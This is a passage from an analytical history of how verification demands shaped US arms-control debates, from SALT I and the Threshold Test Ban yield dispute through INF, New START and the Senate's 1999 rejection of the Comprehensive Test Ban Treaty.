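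The United States had little need of inspectors. Satellites and radars can follow flight tests, and no military would rely on such a complicated weapon without testing it. The Soviet Union did not begin its tests until 1973, so a ban on flight tests in 1970 would have stopped its programme, and the United States could have checked compliance from outside. The Americans had almost finished testing, so the Soviet Union would have needed inspectors to make sure that the United States was not secretly fitting the new warheads. McCloy's committee, the State Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) and Kissinger's own scientific advisers all thought that American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspections.

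According to *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a set of notes presenting the administration's case for SALT I, Washington had wanted to limit testing and deployment because these were the easiest activities to verify, whereas the Soviet plan covered activities that only inspectors could check. This criticism is fair, since no satellite can count the warheads leaving a factory, but it doesn't explain why Washington attached inspections to its own plan.

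The Joint Chiefs of Staff had a different objection, that a moratorium on testing "implies trust, in this case of an unpredictable adversary". The Pentagon did not think it could monitor Soviet missile defences reliably, and wanted multiple warheads to overwhelm them. These officials may well have been sincere. But their worry about Soviet defences was a reason to keep multiple warheads, and inspecting Soviet missiles would not have removed that worry.

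The administration accepted monitoring by satellites and other national technical means for the SALT I limits it wanted, but demanded inspectors for a ban it did not want. This difference alone is weak evidence, because silos are easier to count than warheads. Together with Nixon's private view and his refusal to let Smith propose a ban, it makes a good case that the demand was a pretext. Nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted a ban without inspections, so it is unclear whether the demand changed the outcome.

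Nixon and Kissinger also gave too little weight to what would happen without a ban. In 1969 ACDA warned that the Soviet Union's large missiles might carry eight warheads each by 1978, so 400 of them could aim 3,200 warheads at American silos. In April 1973 Kissinger told Nixon that unlimited deployment could eventually put the United States at a disadvantage. The Soviet Union began deploying multiple warheads in 1974, and by 1979 they were among the weapons that most alarmed critics of SALT II.

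### The halved correction

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, in 1974, but the Senate did not consent to it until 1990. During those sixteen years, Moscow met the American demand for better verification.

The dispute began with the correction for geology. The rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, transmits seismic waves well, so without a correction Soviet tests looked larger than they were, just as the 80-kiloton LONGSHOT test had looked like 300 kilotons. When the two sides began observing the treaty in 1976, the Air Force office that monitors foreign tests reported Soviet explosions far above the limit. Even the Carter administration, which wanted a complete ban, protested privately to Moscow.

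In 1977 the office's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that its estimates needed a correction for geology. But, as van der Vink and Paine explain, the reviewers recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because they did not want to underestimate Soviet tests.

For the LONGSHOT test, for example, the full correction divides the estimated yield by 3.75. Because magnitude depends on the logarithm of the yield, half the correction divides it by only the square root of 3.75, or about 1.94. The estimate would then have been about 155 kilotons, nearly twice the true yield and just above the treaty's limit.

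An agency that fears missing a violation may reasonably prefer overestimating the yield of a test to underestimating it. The Reagan administration, however, used these estimates to publicly accuse the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the evidence and found that, with the best available correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but all of them were within the range that random error would produce if every test had been within that limit.

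Officials also made random error in seismic estimates sound like an opportunity to cheat. They described the estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, which meant that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Robert Barker, the chief American negotiator on testing, told Congress that a Soviet test that appeared to be 150 kilotons might be as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of appearing to be within the 150-kiloton limit, and that the tester could not know in advance whether the estimate would be too high or too low. If the errors were random and independent, two such tests had less than one chance in 1,600 of both appearing legal.

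Seismologists could also have reduced the random error by combining different kinds of seismic wave. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is

F = K^(1/√Z).

Three methods, each with a factor-of-2 uncertainty, would together have an uncertainty of about a factor of 1.5. The government did not formally combine its measurements, so policymakers kept hearing that the uncertainty was a factor of 2.

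In June 1988 William Burns, the director of ACDA, told Congress that the aim was to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. "Right now we don't have that," he said, and he gave this as his reason for calling violations likely. Like Krass's metaphysical school, Burns treated a lack of proof that Moscow was complying as evidence that it was cheating.

Nobody has settled whether the Soviet Union broke the limit. Edward Ifft, who was deputy to the chief American negotiator in 1974, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that he knows of no evidence that settles it, although much about the Soviet programme has come out since. He adds that British seismologists corrected more fully for geology and got lower yields, and that after years of argument specialists accepted the British figures as more accurate. In 1990 the first Bush administration dropped the word "likely" from its annual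 report on Soviet compliance.

### A method that could not monitor a total ban

In 1986 Reagan offered to negotiate a programme for limiting and ultimately ending nuclear tests if the United States and the Soviet Union first solved the verification problems of the threshold treaty. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed.

The administration favoured a technique called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. American officials expected an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismometers would do about as well if the two sides calibrated them properly.

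CORRTEX works only if the tester reveals the place and time of the explosion in advance, so it cannot detect secret tests under a complete ban. In 1988 Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post in nuclear arms control, wrote that some officials saw this limitation as an advantage. They reasoned that the more time the two sides wasted on such techniques, "the easier it will be to stave off demands" for a complete ban. White House officials privately told *Scientific American* something similar. Gaffney opposed a complete ban himself, so he had no obvious reason to invent a story that discredited its opponents.

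The administration also refused chances to collect better seismic data. In 1987 members of Congress proposed installing 12 American stations in the Soviet Union, and Moscow seemed willing, but the White House rejected the plan. The following June the administration told Congress that such stations would serve "no practical purpose", but also complained that there were too few data to support the accuracy claimed for seismic estimates. Van der Vink and Paine had a stake in this dispute, because their organisations were setting up their own stations in the Soviet Union, but the contradiction is in the administration's own testimony.

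In August 1988 Soviet scientists watched the Americans use CORRTEX to measure an American test in Nevada. The *Washington Post* reported that it gave readings of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty's limit. American officials said that the test had complied with the treaty. The readings were within the method's margin of error, and the Americans also knew a good deal about their own bomb. But they had been much less willing to attribute high readings of Soviet tests to measurement error.

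The negotiators eventually agreed on new protocols that gave Washington most of what it had asked for. Each side would announce its tests in advance. The other could send inspectors to tests above 35 kilotons, measure those above 50 with CORRTEX, and record specified tests at three seismic stations on the testing country's territory. The Senate consented unanimously on 25 September 1990. The senators who had worried about measuring Soviet yields supported the threshold treaty once Moscow met the demand, as people with sincere doubts would.

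The promised progress towards a total ban did not follow. Moscow had met the original demand, but the Bush administration then told the Senate that it would need an undefined period of experience with the new system before it could consider further limits. Reagan and Bush had both openly opposed a total ban, which their administrations said was against the national interest, but they were less open about using the argument over yields to postpone it.

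Delaying ratification was also a poor precaution against Soviet cheating. Both countries said they were observing the 150-kiloton limit, so the United States accepted the restriction without getting the data exchange and inspections. Ifft calls this "bizarre". The treaty took effect on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet test. Apart from a trial in Kazakhstan in 1988, the Americans never used the close-range measurements they had spent years demanding. Progress towards a total ban came from Congress, which imposed a moratorium on American tests in 1992.

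### Inspections "anywhere, anytime"

Krass suspected that Vice President Bush's 1984 proposals for a chemical weapons ban, which would have let inspectors go almost anywhere at short notice, were meant for the Soviet Union to refuse. In March 1987 the United States made a similar proposal in the talks on intermediate-range missiles. This time the Soviet Union accepted, to the Americans' surprise, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a Washington group that publishes declassified documents. In April Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz an even more thorough system than the United States was prepared for. The Americans evidently expected a refusal, but that doesn't prove they wanted one.

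In August Washington dropped its demand for permanent inspectors at missile plants and for most of the short-notice inspections. Officials gave two explanations, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*. Phyllis Oakley, a State Department spokeswoman, said that Gorbachev had since agreed to eliminate all the missiles instead of keeping 100 warheads on each side, and that a total ban was easier to check. Other officials said that the earlier plan would have helped Moscow spy on Western facilities unconnected with the treaty. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, also warned against letting the Soviet Union use verification to acquire American technology.

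Oakley's explanation works well for the plants. Under a total ban the production lines would close, so there would be no legal missiles leaving them to count. The United States still demanded factory inspections in the talks on long-range missiles, where both sides would keep some, and it got them in START I.

Her explanation works less well for the short-notice inspections. A side that meant to cheat would hide its missiles outside its declared sites, where a total ban would not make them easier to find. Fear of espionage explains this part of the retreat better. Several European countries that hosted American missiles were also uneasy about inspections on their territory.

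In his *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*, Reagan told the Senate that inspectors would visit specified locations, and that the arrangements protected other sensitive American and allied facilities. The treaty gave inspectors much less access than "anywhere, anytime", but far more than either side had allowed before. American and Soviet inspectors carried out more than 230 inspections in the first year, according to the encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

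The administration therefore reduced its demand when Moscow was ready to meet it. Some officials may have made the original demand only because they expected Moscow to refuse. Or they may never have thought hard about Soviet inspectors in American factories, because until 1987 there was little chance of any coming. Either way, the administration was willing to sign a treaty once the terms suited it, so the change is poor evidence that Reagan would have opposed every agreement.

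The chemical weapons talks followed the same pattern but took longer. The Soviet Union did not admit that it possessed chemical weapons until 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Move Toward Pact to Ban Chemical Arms* reported that the Soviet Union accepted the principle of on-site inspection that year and agreed to send scientists to an American chemical weapons depot in Utah. In August it also accepted mandatory challenge inspections.

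Western governments then had to decide how much access they would give. The Federation of American Scientists, which supported a ban, listed the perceived threat to military secrets among the problems still to solve. Three years later Graham Cooper (1990), a technical adviser to the British delegation, wrote in *Inspections on Request* that the scope of challenge inspections remained a particular difficulty, so the United States was not the only government that found the subject difficult. The convention signed in 1993 lets inspectors go to any suspected site, but allows the host country to limit what they see to protect unrelated secrets.

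Some critics outside the government responded to these concessions by raising their standard. In his paper for the Heritage Foundation, Dewey called on-site inspection "a crucial requirement" for most agreements, but then argued that even prompt access to any suspicious facility might not be enough. He wrote that the Soviet Union was vast and its missiles were small enough to hide. A later Heritage paper, *The Chemical Weapons Treaty*, said that inspectors could not catch violators who were serious about concealment.

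These papers make arguments with some force, so they do not show that anyone changed their demands in bad faith. Many chemicals used in weapons also go into fertilisers and pesticides, so inspectors may find a suspicious chemical in an innocent factory. Inspectors also need to know where to go, and the Los Angeles Times opinion piece *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* pointed out that satellites and eavesdropping would have to supply the reasons for any challenge. But it is hard to see what verification would be enough if inspectors with access to every site are not.

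An example of Dewey's shows why it matters to compare a treaty with having none. American intelligence put the number of Soviet SS-20 launchers at 440. Dewey asked what would happen if Moscow really had 800 and the two sides agreed to cut their forces by half. He said that Moscow would keep 400 instead of the expected 220. He understated the danger, because a cheater who declared only 440 and scrapped half of those would keep 580. Without a treaty, however, Moscow could keep all 800.

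A full comparison must also include what the United States would give up. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. The Soviet Union could have hidden several hundred of those missiles and still have given up more than the United States did.

### The Moscow Treaty and New START

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 is a test of whether people who demanded strict verification in one treaty accepted weaker checks in another. It had no verification provisions of its own, although the United States and Russia had until the end of 2012 to make the cuts it required.

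Some of the treaty's supporters praised its lack of monitoring provisions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Verification, GOP style* (2010), a blog post from a group that supports arms control treaties, quotes five Republican senators from the debate of March 2003. Jon Kyl of Arizona called the treaty "a masterstroke" and was glad that it lacked the arcane definitions and monitoring provisions of earlier agreements. John Warner said the two governments had deliberately rejected the distrust of the Cold War. Jim Bunning thought the level of verification was "what is needed".

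The post uses these quotations to accuse Republicans of judging New START, which had inspections, by a stricter standard. The quotations are weaker evidence than they look, because three of the senators quoted, Warner, Bill Frist and Wayne Allard, had left the Senate before it considered New START, and Bunning did not vote on it. Kyl voted against New START, but the post quotes nothing he said about its verification. The Senate had also approved the Moscow Treaty unanimously, so Democrats who later praised New START's inspections had accepted a treaty without any.

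Paula DeSutter, the assistant secretary of state responsible for verification under the second President Bush, is a better example. In 2007 she told Reuters that many provisions of START I were no longer necessary, including its detailed lists of weapons and its verification measures. In 2010 she argued that New START was weak on verification. She also said the Obama administration should not have let START I expire if it considered the treaty's data critical.

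There are reasonable grounds for demanding less of the Moscow Treaty. Relations with Russia were better in 2003 than after it invaded Georgia in 2008. The Bush administration had announced its own reductions before the treaty and meant to make them with or without it. START I was also in force in 2003, so American inspectors were still visiting Russian bases.

The argument about START I's inspections is the best of these, but it doesn't help DeSutter. The inspections were due to end in December 2009, three years before the Moscow Treaty's deadline, and in 2007 she saw no need to keep START I's detailed measures. She could still say that the war in Georgia had changed her mind. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the first President Bush, suggested that some of New START's critics simply did not want to give Obama a victory before the midterm elections.

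### Violations the doubters were right about

People who expected Moscow to cheat had an honest reason to demand strict verification, because Moscow sometimes did cheat. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. The radar at Krasnoyarsk stood about 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across more than 2,200 miles of Soviet territory. According to Dewey, American intelligence took about 18 months to notice it because nobody was looking for a radar there. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it violated the treaty. The critics were right about the violation and the slow detection, although American satellites found the radar long before it could operate.

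The Soviet biological weapons programme was much more serious. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous network of laboratories and factories. Western governments suspected violations, but learned much of the programme's extent only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. This case supports the demand for inspectors better than Krasnoyarsk does, because a satellite photograph of a laboratory does not show what the scientists inside are making. Inspectors might still have missed the programme, since similar equipment can produce germs for weapons and for vaccines.

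Russia later broke the INF Treaty too. In 2014 the United States accused it of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a prohibited range, and in 2018 the NATO allies endorsed the finding. Russia denied the charge. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, as its terms provided, so American intelligence had to find the missile without them. The case shows that even a treaty with unusually strict inspections may not prevent cheating forever, and it suggests that negotiators should be cautious about letting inspections end before the treaty does.

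Opponents of a treaty can sincerely doubt that it is verifiable even when that doubt helps their case. Officials who believed that the United States needed to test new warheads had good reason to look for weaknesses in the monitoring of Soviet tests, and some of the weaknesses they found were real. Van der Vink and Paine complain that the institutions that judged whether the government could verify a test ban also opposed the ban. This conflict of interest could bias the institutions' conclusions without anyone lying.

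An objection raised with a bad motive can still be true. Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile in 1970, whatever reply Nixon and Kissinger hoped to get from Moscow, so a ban on multiple warheads needed another method of verification. Smith proposed banning the flight tests, which American radars could track.

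## Did doubts about verification defeat the test ban treaty in 1999?

The fourth premise is that the demand for impossible verification defeats the treaty. The best case for checking this is the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate rejected on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Doubts about verification probably did not decide the vote. Opponents raised them throughout the debate, and they were right that nobody could verify a ban on explosions of every size. But many were more worried that American warheads would become unreliable without tests, and better monitoring of Russia or China could not have reassured them about that.

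### Two years of delay and twelve days of debate

President Clinton signed the treaty in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to consider it until Clinton submitted two unrelated sets of agreements, on missile defence and climate change. Clinton later complained that the treaty's opponents had refused for two years to hold a single hearing. The complaint was unfair to the Senate as a whole, because a Senate transcript shows that one subcommittee had already heard testimony on the treaty.

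In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators called for hearings, and in September Byron Dorgan of North Dakota threatened to hold up the Senate's other business until it considered the treaty. On 22 September Democratic leaders met Clinton's national security adviser, Sandy Berger. They discussed whether Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, might suddenly call a vote, and decided it was unlikely.

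They did not know how well the opponents had prepared. Sykes reports that Senators Jon Kyl of Arizona and Paul Coverdell of Georgia had spent months working in secret with their staffs on briefing books against the treaty, which they gave only to senators likely to vote no. One of Helms's aides said he had worked on nothing else for two years. Kyl also lobbied undecided Republicans with the help of James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defense.

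Daryl Kimball, who directed a coalition of groups campaigning for the treaty, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* that opponents had, by Kyl's account, persuaded 34 senators by 14 September, just enough to block the treaty. By the end of the month they had 42.

Lott then offered a vote within days. The Democrats bargained for slightly more time and accepted on 1 October. They feared the treaty would otherwise not come up until mid-2001 or later. Joseph Biden thought that if the treaty was going to fail, the world should at least know who had defeated it. The agreement provided for 14 hours of general debate and allowed each party's leaders only one amendment.

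Two days later the *Washington Post* published its report on the CIA's doubts about monitoring small Russian tests. Sykes calls it one of the articles that most damaged the treaty's chances. But by Kyl's count, the opponents had enough votes 19 days before it appeared, and nine days before the second of the two suspected Russian tests. The article may have hardened some wavering senators, but it can't have given the opponents the third of the Senate they needed to block the treaty.

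Doubts about verification could still have had an effect earlier. The CIA had briefed congressional staff on its new assessment before Lott scheduled the vote, and the arguments about verification in Kyl's briefing books may have won over some senators. Kyl was also not a neutral source for the count.

The Senate held hearings from 5 to 7 October. According to Sykes, the only witness who testified specifically about verification was General John Gordon, the deputy director of the CIA, who spoke in a closed session. Sykes had no doubt that the team that had mishandled the 1997 earthquake in the Kara Sea also misinformed senators in 1999, but he cited no direct evidence.

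In the open hearings, Defense Secretary William Cohen and General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted that some small tests might escape detection. They argued that such tests would not matter militarily, as Harold Brown had argued about small violations of SALT II.

### The attempt to postpone the vote

By 5 October the leaders of both parties knew that the treaty did not have 67 votes. Lott was willing to postpone the vote if Clinton asked for a delay and promised not to bring the treaty back during his presidency. Clinton asked for the delay but would not make the promise. On 8 October he said there was no time to draft the safeguards that would win enough votes, according to the State Department news report *Clinton Asks Senate To Delay Vote On Nuclear Test Ban* (International Information Programs, 1999).

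On 12 October, 62 senators wrote to the party leaders to support a delay. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, pledged not to seek a vote before 2001 unless the international situation changed unexpectedly, and Lott tentatively agreed to this. But changing the schedule required the consent of all 100 senators, and Kyl, Helms, Coverdell, James Inhofe and Bob Smith refused. Smith said that a delay would let the White House claim to have saved the treaty, and that there was "no conservative victory in that."

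The Democrats could still try to take the treaty off the Senate's calendar, which needed only a simple majority. They lost on 13 October, when the Senate voted 55 to 45 to return to the treaty. Every Republican voted to go ahead (Congressional Record, 1999), including Richard Lugar, John Warner and Pete Domenici, who had asked for a delay. They also included the only four Republicans who voted for the treaty later that day: John Chafee, James Jeffords, Gordon Smith and Arlen Specter. If five Republicans had changed sides, the motion would have failed on a tie.

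Party loyalty therefore helps explain why the Senate voted on the treaty that day, but it less easily explains why the treaty fell 19 votes short, because most of the Republicans who wanted a delay also said they opposed the treaty.

### What the opponents objected to

Opponents mainly objected that American weapons would become unreliable without tests, that other countries could cheat undetected, that nobody would punish those who were caught, and that the ban would last forever. They also doubted that the treaty would stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

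A letter from six former secretaries of defense was probably their most influential document. Schlesinger signed it, along with Frank Carlucci, Donald Rumsfeld, Dick Cheney, Caspar Weinberger and Melvin Laird. They wrote that the "dominant, inescapable result" of the treaty would be a decline in confidence in American nuclear weapons. Most of the letter explained why:

- A warhead has thousands of parts, which corrode and change as they age. The government had expected American warheads to last about 20 years.
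- Replacement parts would differ from the originals, because manufacturers had closed and new environmental rules banned some of the old chemicals. Without tests, nobody could be certain that the replacements worked.
- After 30 years without testing, the people looking after the weapons would never have designed or tested one.
- The programme of computer simulations and laboratory experiments that was meant to replace testing, known as stockpile stewardship, would not be mature for at least ten years.

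The six raised verification last, writing that nobody could verify a ban on very small explosions, that tests below 1 kiloton could be militarily useful, and that muffling could hide larger tests.

The Congressional Record (1999) for 8 October contains three other letters from former officials, and none of them mentions verification. Bob Dole, the former Republican leader in the Senate, wrote about the arsenal, rogue states and missile defence. General John Vessey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted the United States to develop new nuclear weapons and keep the right to test them. Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch, a former director of central intelligence, asked the Senate to postpone the vote. They said the treaty could not take effect soon anyway, and that the government had not shown that it could maintain the weapons without testing.

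In the Senate, Lott and Helms emphasized verification. Bob Smith, who chaired the subcommittee that oversaw nuclear weapons, listed it first among his three objections but called the safety and reliability of the arsenal "my most serious concern". In the Congressional Record for 12 October, he told senators to vote for the treaty if they trusted stockpile stewardship to guarantee the weapons forever, and against it if they did not. He also said that other countries' tests could not be verified, but he did not suggest that better verification would settle whether to approve the treaty.

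The objection about the arsenal had weaknesses. Lott claimed that about a third of the warhead designs introduced since 1958 had needed tests to resolve problems after deployment, and that testing had revealed the problem in three quarters of these cases. Kimball answered with a 1996 study by the three weapons laboratories that counted about 830 defects found between 1958 and 1993, fewer than 1 per cent of them through nuclear tests. Of the 387 tests since 1970, only one had revealed a flaw caused by ageing.

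This is a good answer to the claim that tests are needed to find defects, but the six former secretaries also worried about checking repairs. The physicist Richard Garwin told the Senate that parts remade to the original specifications would be as good as new. The six doubted that anyone could still meet those specifications.

The directors of the three laboratories supplied arguments for both sides. They testified on 7 October that the country was entering "uncharted waters", with no guarantee that stockpile stewardship would succeed. The next day they wrote that they were confident the program could maintain the weapons without testing if fully supported. They also pointed out that the United States could withdraw from the treaty if it could no longer certify an important weapon. Smith replied that by then it might be too late to catch up.

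Several opponents particularly disliked the combination of a zero-yield ban and unlimited duration. Smith said that no president before Clinton had proposed both. Specter quoted President Eisenhower's 1958 letter to the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, which proposed stopping nuclear tests "not just for two or three years, but indefinitely". The letter shows that the idea of a ban without a time limit was not new, but it does not show that Eisenhower would have banned even the smallest tests.

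### Lugar's reasons

Senator Lugar, an Indiana Republican, is the hardest opponent to accuse of using verification as a pretext. In *Statement by Senator Lugar (R-IN) in Opposition of the CTBT* (Lugar, 1999), he pointed out that he had fought for Senate approval of the INF Treaty, START I, START II, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. He also criticised his own party's leaders, though not by name, for an "abrupt and truncated" process that was "highly politicized".

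Part of Lugar's case on verification concerned the inspection rules. Under the test ban, at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council had to approve each inspection, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention an inspection went ahead unless the members voted to stop it. The test ban also let the inspected country put 50 square kilometres off limits. Lugar compared this with Iraq's attempts to keep United Nations inspectors out of presidential palaces.

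A treaty could meet Lugar's demand, because he was asking for rules that governments had already accepted for chemical weapons, not for proof that no violation existed. The demand would still have been hard to meet in 1999, because 61 countries had negotiated the test ban treaty and more than 150 had signed it.

His technical claims were weaker. He said it was commonly understood that the United States could not detect explosions below "a few kilotons", which was too pessimistic for many places, including Russia's test site. He also repeated a press report that suspected Russian tests there took place in a large granite cave. Sykes answered that the test site has no granite, and that caves are usually too shallow to contain even a very small nuclear explosion. Large, deep caves are usually full of water, which would transmit the shock instead of muffling it. Nobody corrected claims like this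 during the debate, so one of the best-informed senators may have relied on a false one.

Lugar's statement comes closest to setting an unattainable standard when it discusses American warheads. He wrote that if the country was to rely on something other than testing, "we must have complete faith in its efficacy." The laboratory directors said that no such guarantee was possible. Testing could not provide one either, because it destroys the warhead tested and gives no certainty about the others. Kimball similarly complained that senators wrongly assumed a credible deterrent needed an absolute guarantee. His complaint resembles the charge against people who demand perfect verification, but it concerned the country's own weapons.

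Lugar also argued that there was no effective way to enforce the treaty. Russia or China could veto any punishment by the Security Council, and the United States was already struggling to maintain sanctions against Iraq. A country that built a secret bomb would already have broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids most countries from having nuclear weapons, so he saw no reason why another promise would stop it from testing. Better monitoring would not have answered this objection or the one Malcolm Wallop made in 1983.

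An article that opponents put into the *Congressional Record* said that Lugar had given the treaty the "kiss-of-death", because other Republicans could now vote against it without serious political repercussions at home. His statement probably helped them, but he announced his position on 7 October, when Kyl already had more than enough votes to defeat the treaty.

### Could a better offer on verification have won 19 votes?

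Perfect monitoring, able to detect every nuclear explosion anywhere, would have removed only some of the objections to the treaty. It would have addressed Paul Robinson's fear that other countries would test secretly below the threshold of detection, and it would have given Lugar one less reason to vote no. But the six former secretaries would still have thought that American warheads were becoming less reliable, and Vessey would still have wanted to test new ones.

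If supporters could instead have proved that American warheads would work for the next 50 years without testing, senators would still have worried about secret tests by other countries, but the main objection of Smith and the six would have disappeared. A country that is certain its weapons work also has less to fear from small improvements in a rival's. Such a guarantee would probably have won more votes than one on verification, but nobody could give it.

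The exchange between Cohen and Olympia Snowe, a moderate Republican from Maine, suggests the same. She asked him whether he would support the treaty without the stockpile stewardship programme. He said no, and added that anyone who doubted the programme would have to favour a return to testing. Snowe voted against the treaty. The exchange does not prove why, but it shows that at least one possible supporter was asking about the stewardship programme.

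The real offers on verification were more modest. Clinton had already promised six safeguards, two of which covered better treaty monitoring and better intelligence on other countries' nuclear weapons. Bill Richardson, the energy secretary, had just discussed ways to make activities at test sites easier to check while in Moscow. The Senate could have added conditions on these points, but the agreement on amendments left almost no room to negotiate them.

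Allowing very small tests would have answered both sets of doubts. The treaty would have banned only explosions that monitors had a reasonable chance of finding, and American scientists could have used small tests to check some of their repairs. After the vote, some commentators proposed renegotiating the treaty to permit low-yield tests and give it an end date. Kimball thought it was naive to expect other countries to reopen the treaty. Senators who wanted to test and senators who wanted a treaty they could verify could both support the proposal, which makes their motives hard to tell apart.

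More time might have won the treaty enough votes. Bunn, in *Senate CTBT Rejection Not The End*, thought that only a dozen or so Republicans were irreconcilably opposed to treaty limits on American weapons, which would leave enough others to reach the 67 votes needed. He counted 24 Republicans among the 62 senators who asked for a delay, while the Arms Control Association counted 17. Added to all 45 Democrats, 24 Republicans would make 69 votes, but 17 would make only 62. The total of 69 is right only if everyone who wanted a delay could eventually have supported the treaty.

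Some senators who opposed the treaty said they might support a revised one. International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999) describes how Chuck Hagel, who voted no, joined the Democrat Joseph Lieberman the day after the vote in promising to look for changes that would win enough votes. Warner, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, wanted a commission under Schlesinger to find an acceptable treaty. Such promises are easy to make after a vote, and Schlesinger was an odd choice for anyone hoping to save the existing treaty. The Senate has not voted on the treaty again.

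### Rival explanations

Sykes emphasised technical errors in the claims about hidden tests. Supporters had almost no time to answer these claims, and in 1995 Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had examined similar ones in the 1980s. The errors could have influenced some senators, but Sykes also thought that verification and the reliability of American weapons had long been proxies for a larger disagreement about how to prevent nuclear war. If he was right, correcting the errors might have changed few votes.

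Kimball's *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification* (1999) gave more weight to politics. Clinton never appointed a coordinator for the treaty campaign, although he had appointed one for the expansion of NATO in 1998. In September the treaty's supporters believed that 20 to 25 senators were undecided and that they needed to win about 15 of them. If Kyl's count was right, the opponents already had enough votes to defeat the treaty. Kimball also suggested that many Republicans cared more about hurting Clinton than about nuclear testing. The Senate had acquitted him in an impeachment trial that February.

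The short debate supports part of this account. Lott said that, among recent treaties, only the Chemical Weapons Convention had received as many hours of floor debate. Daschle answered that the INF Treaty had received 23 days of committee hearings and 9 days on the Senate floor, and START I had received 19 days of hearings and 5 on the floor. Both could be right, because Lott counted only floor debate and not the hearings, where senators usually examine a treaty most closely.

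Partisanship is a poor explanation for the opposition of Lugar, or of Dole, who had supported Clinton over Kosovo and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It cannot fully explain other senators' votes either. Specter, who voted for the treaty, recalled Warner telling him that the hearings could justify a vote either way, depending on how one looked at the evidence. Because the evidence could support either vote, party loyalty could decide a senator's vote even if he sincerely believed the reasons he gave.

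The opponents said that they had judged the treaty on its merits. In *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control*, Mackubin Owens (1999), a professor at the Naval War College, summarised their case under four headings, starting with the treaty's failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and ending with verification. He noted that China, India and Pakistan had all tested after the United States stopped in 1992, so the American example had not restrained them. Supporters could reply that none of these countries had been bound by a treaty in force. Owens also doubted that Clinton would punish a violation even if someone detected it. Neither argument depends on how well seismometers can detect tests.

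The best explanation combines these accounts. Concerns about the arsenal and the treaty's doubtful benefits gave many Republicans a serious reason to vote no, and verification gave them another. Kyl secured commitments from Republicans with doubts before the treaty's supporters knew there was a contest, and partisanship stopped the Senate from delaying the vote. Without the verification argument, the treaty would probably have lost by less, but it fell 19 votes short, and that argument alone is unlikely to have changed that many votes.

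### Two treaties that passed

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 and New START in December 2010, although opponents said neither could be adequately verified.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Comprehensive Test Ban (1999) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate vote | 74–26 | 48–51 | 71–26 |
| Main doubt about verification | Small secret stocks and factories are hard to find | Very small or muffled tests are hard to detect | Inspectors see only a sample of Russia's warheads |
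| What the United States gave up | Weapons it was already destroying | All nuclear tests, permanently | Some deployed warheads, missiles and bombers |
| What senators received | 28 conditions and a letter from Clinton | Six safeguards | Money for the nuclear arsenal and assurances on missile defence |

The doubts about verifying the Chemical Weapons Convention were at least as serious as those about verifying the test ban. In 1994 James Woolsey, then director of central intelligence, told the Senate that he could not claim high confidence in detecting violations, especially small ones. Schlesinger, Rumsfeld, Weinberger and Cheney all opposed the convention in 1997, two years before they signed the letter against the test ban.

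The convention had also nearly failed in September 1996, when Dole, then running for president, questioned whether it was verifiable and whether enough countries would join. The administration saw that it might lose and asked for a postponement, which the Senate allowed. Over the following months the administration negotiated 28 conditions with Republican senators. One prevented inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to foreign laboratories. Another protected American companies from inspections without a search warrant. Both made inspections less intrusive, so they can't have won votes by improving verification.

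The administration also agreed to merge the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency into the State Department, which Helms had long wanted. Helms still voted against the convention, but he let it out of his committee. Dole endorsed the convention the day before the vote. On the day of the vote, Clinton promised Lott in a letter that he would withdraw from it if other countries misused its rules on sharing chemical technology, and Lott then voted in favour.

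The Senate also voted to remove a condition that would have blocked ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention until the president certified that it was effectively verifiable. Depending on how strictly a president interpreted it, the condition could have blocked ratification permanently. A majority of senators knew that monitoring had serious gaps and approved the convention anyway. American law already required the destruction of most of the country's chemical weapons, so senators had no worry comparable to the one about untested warheads.

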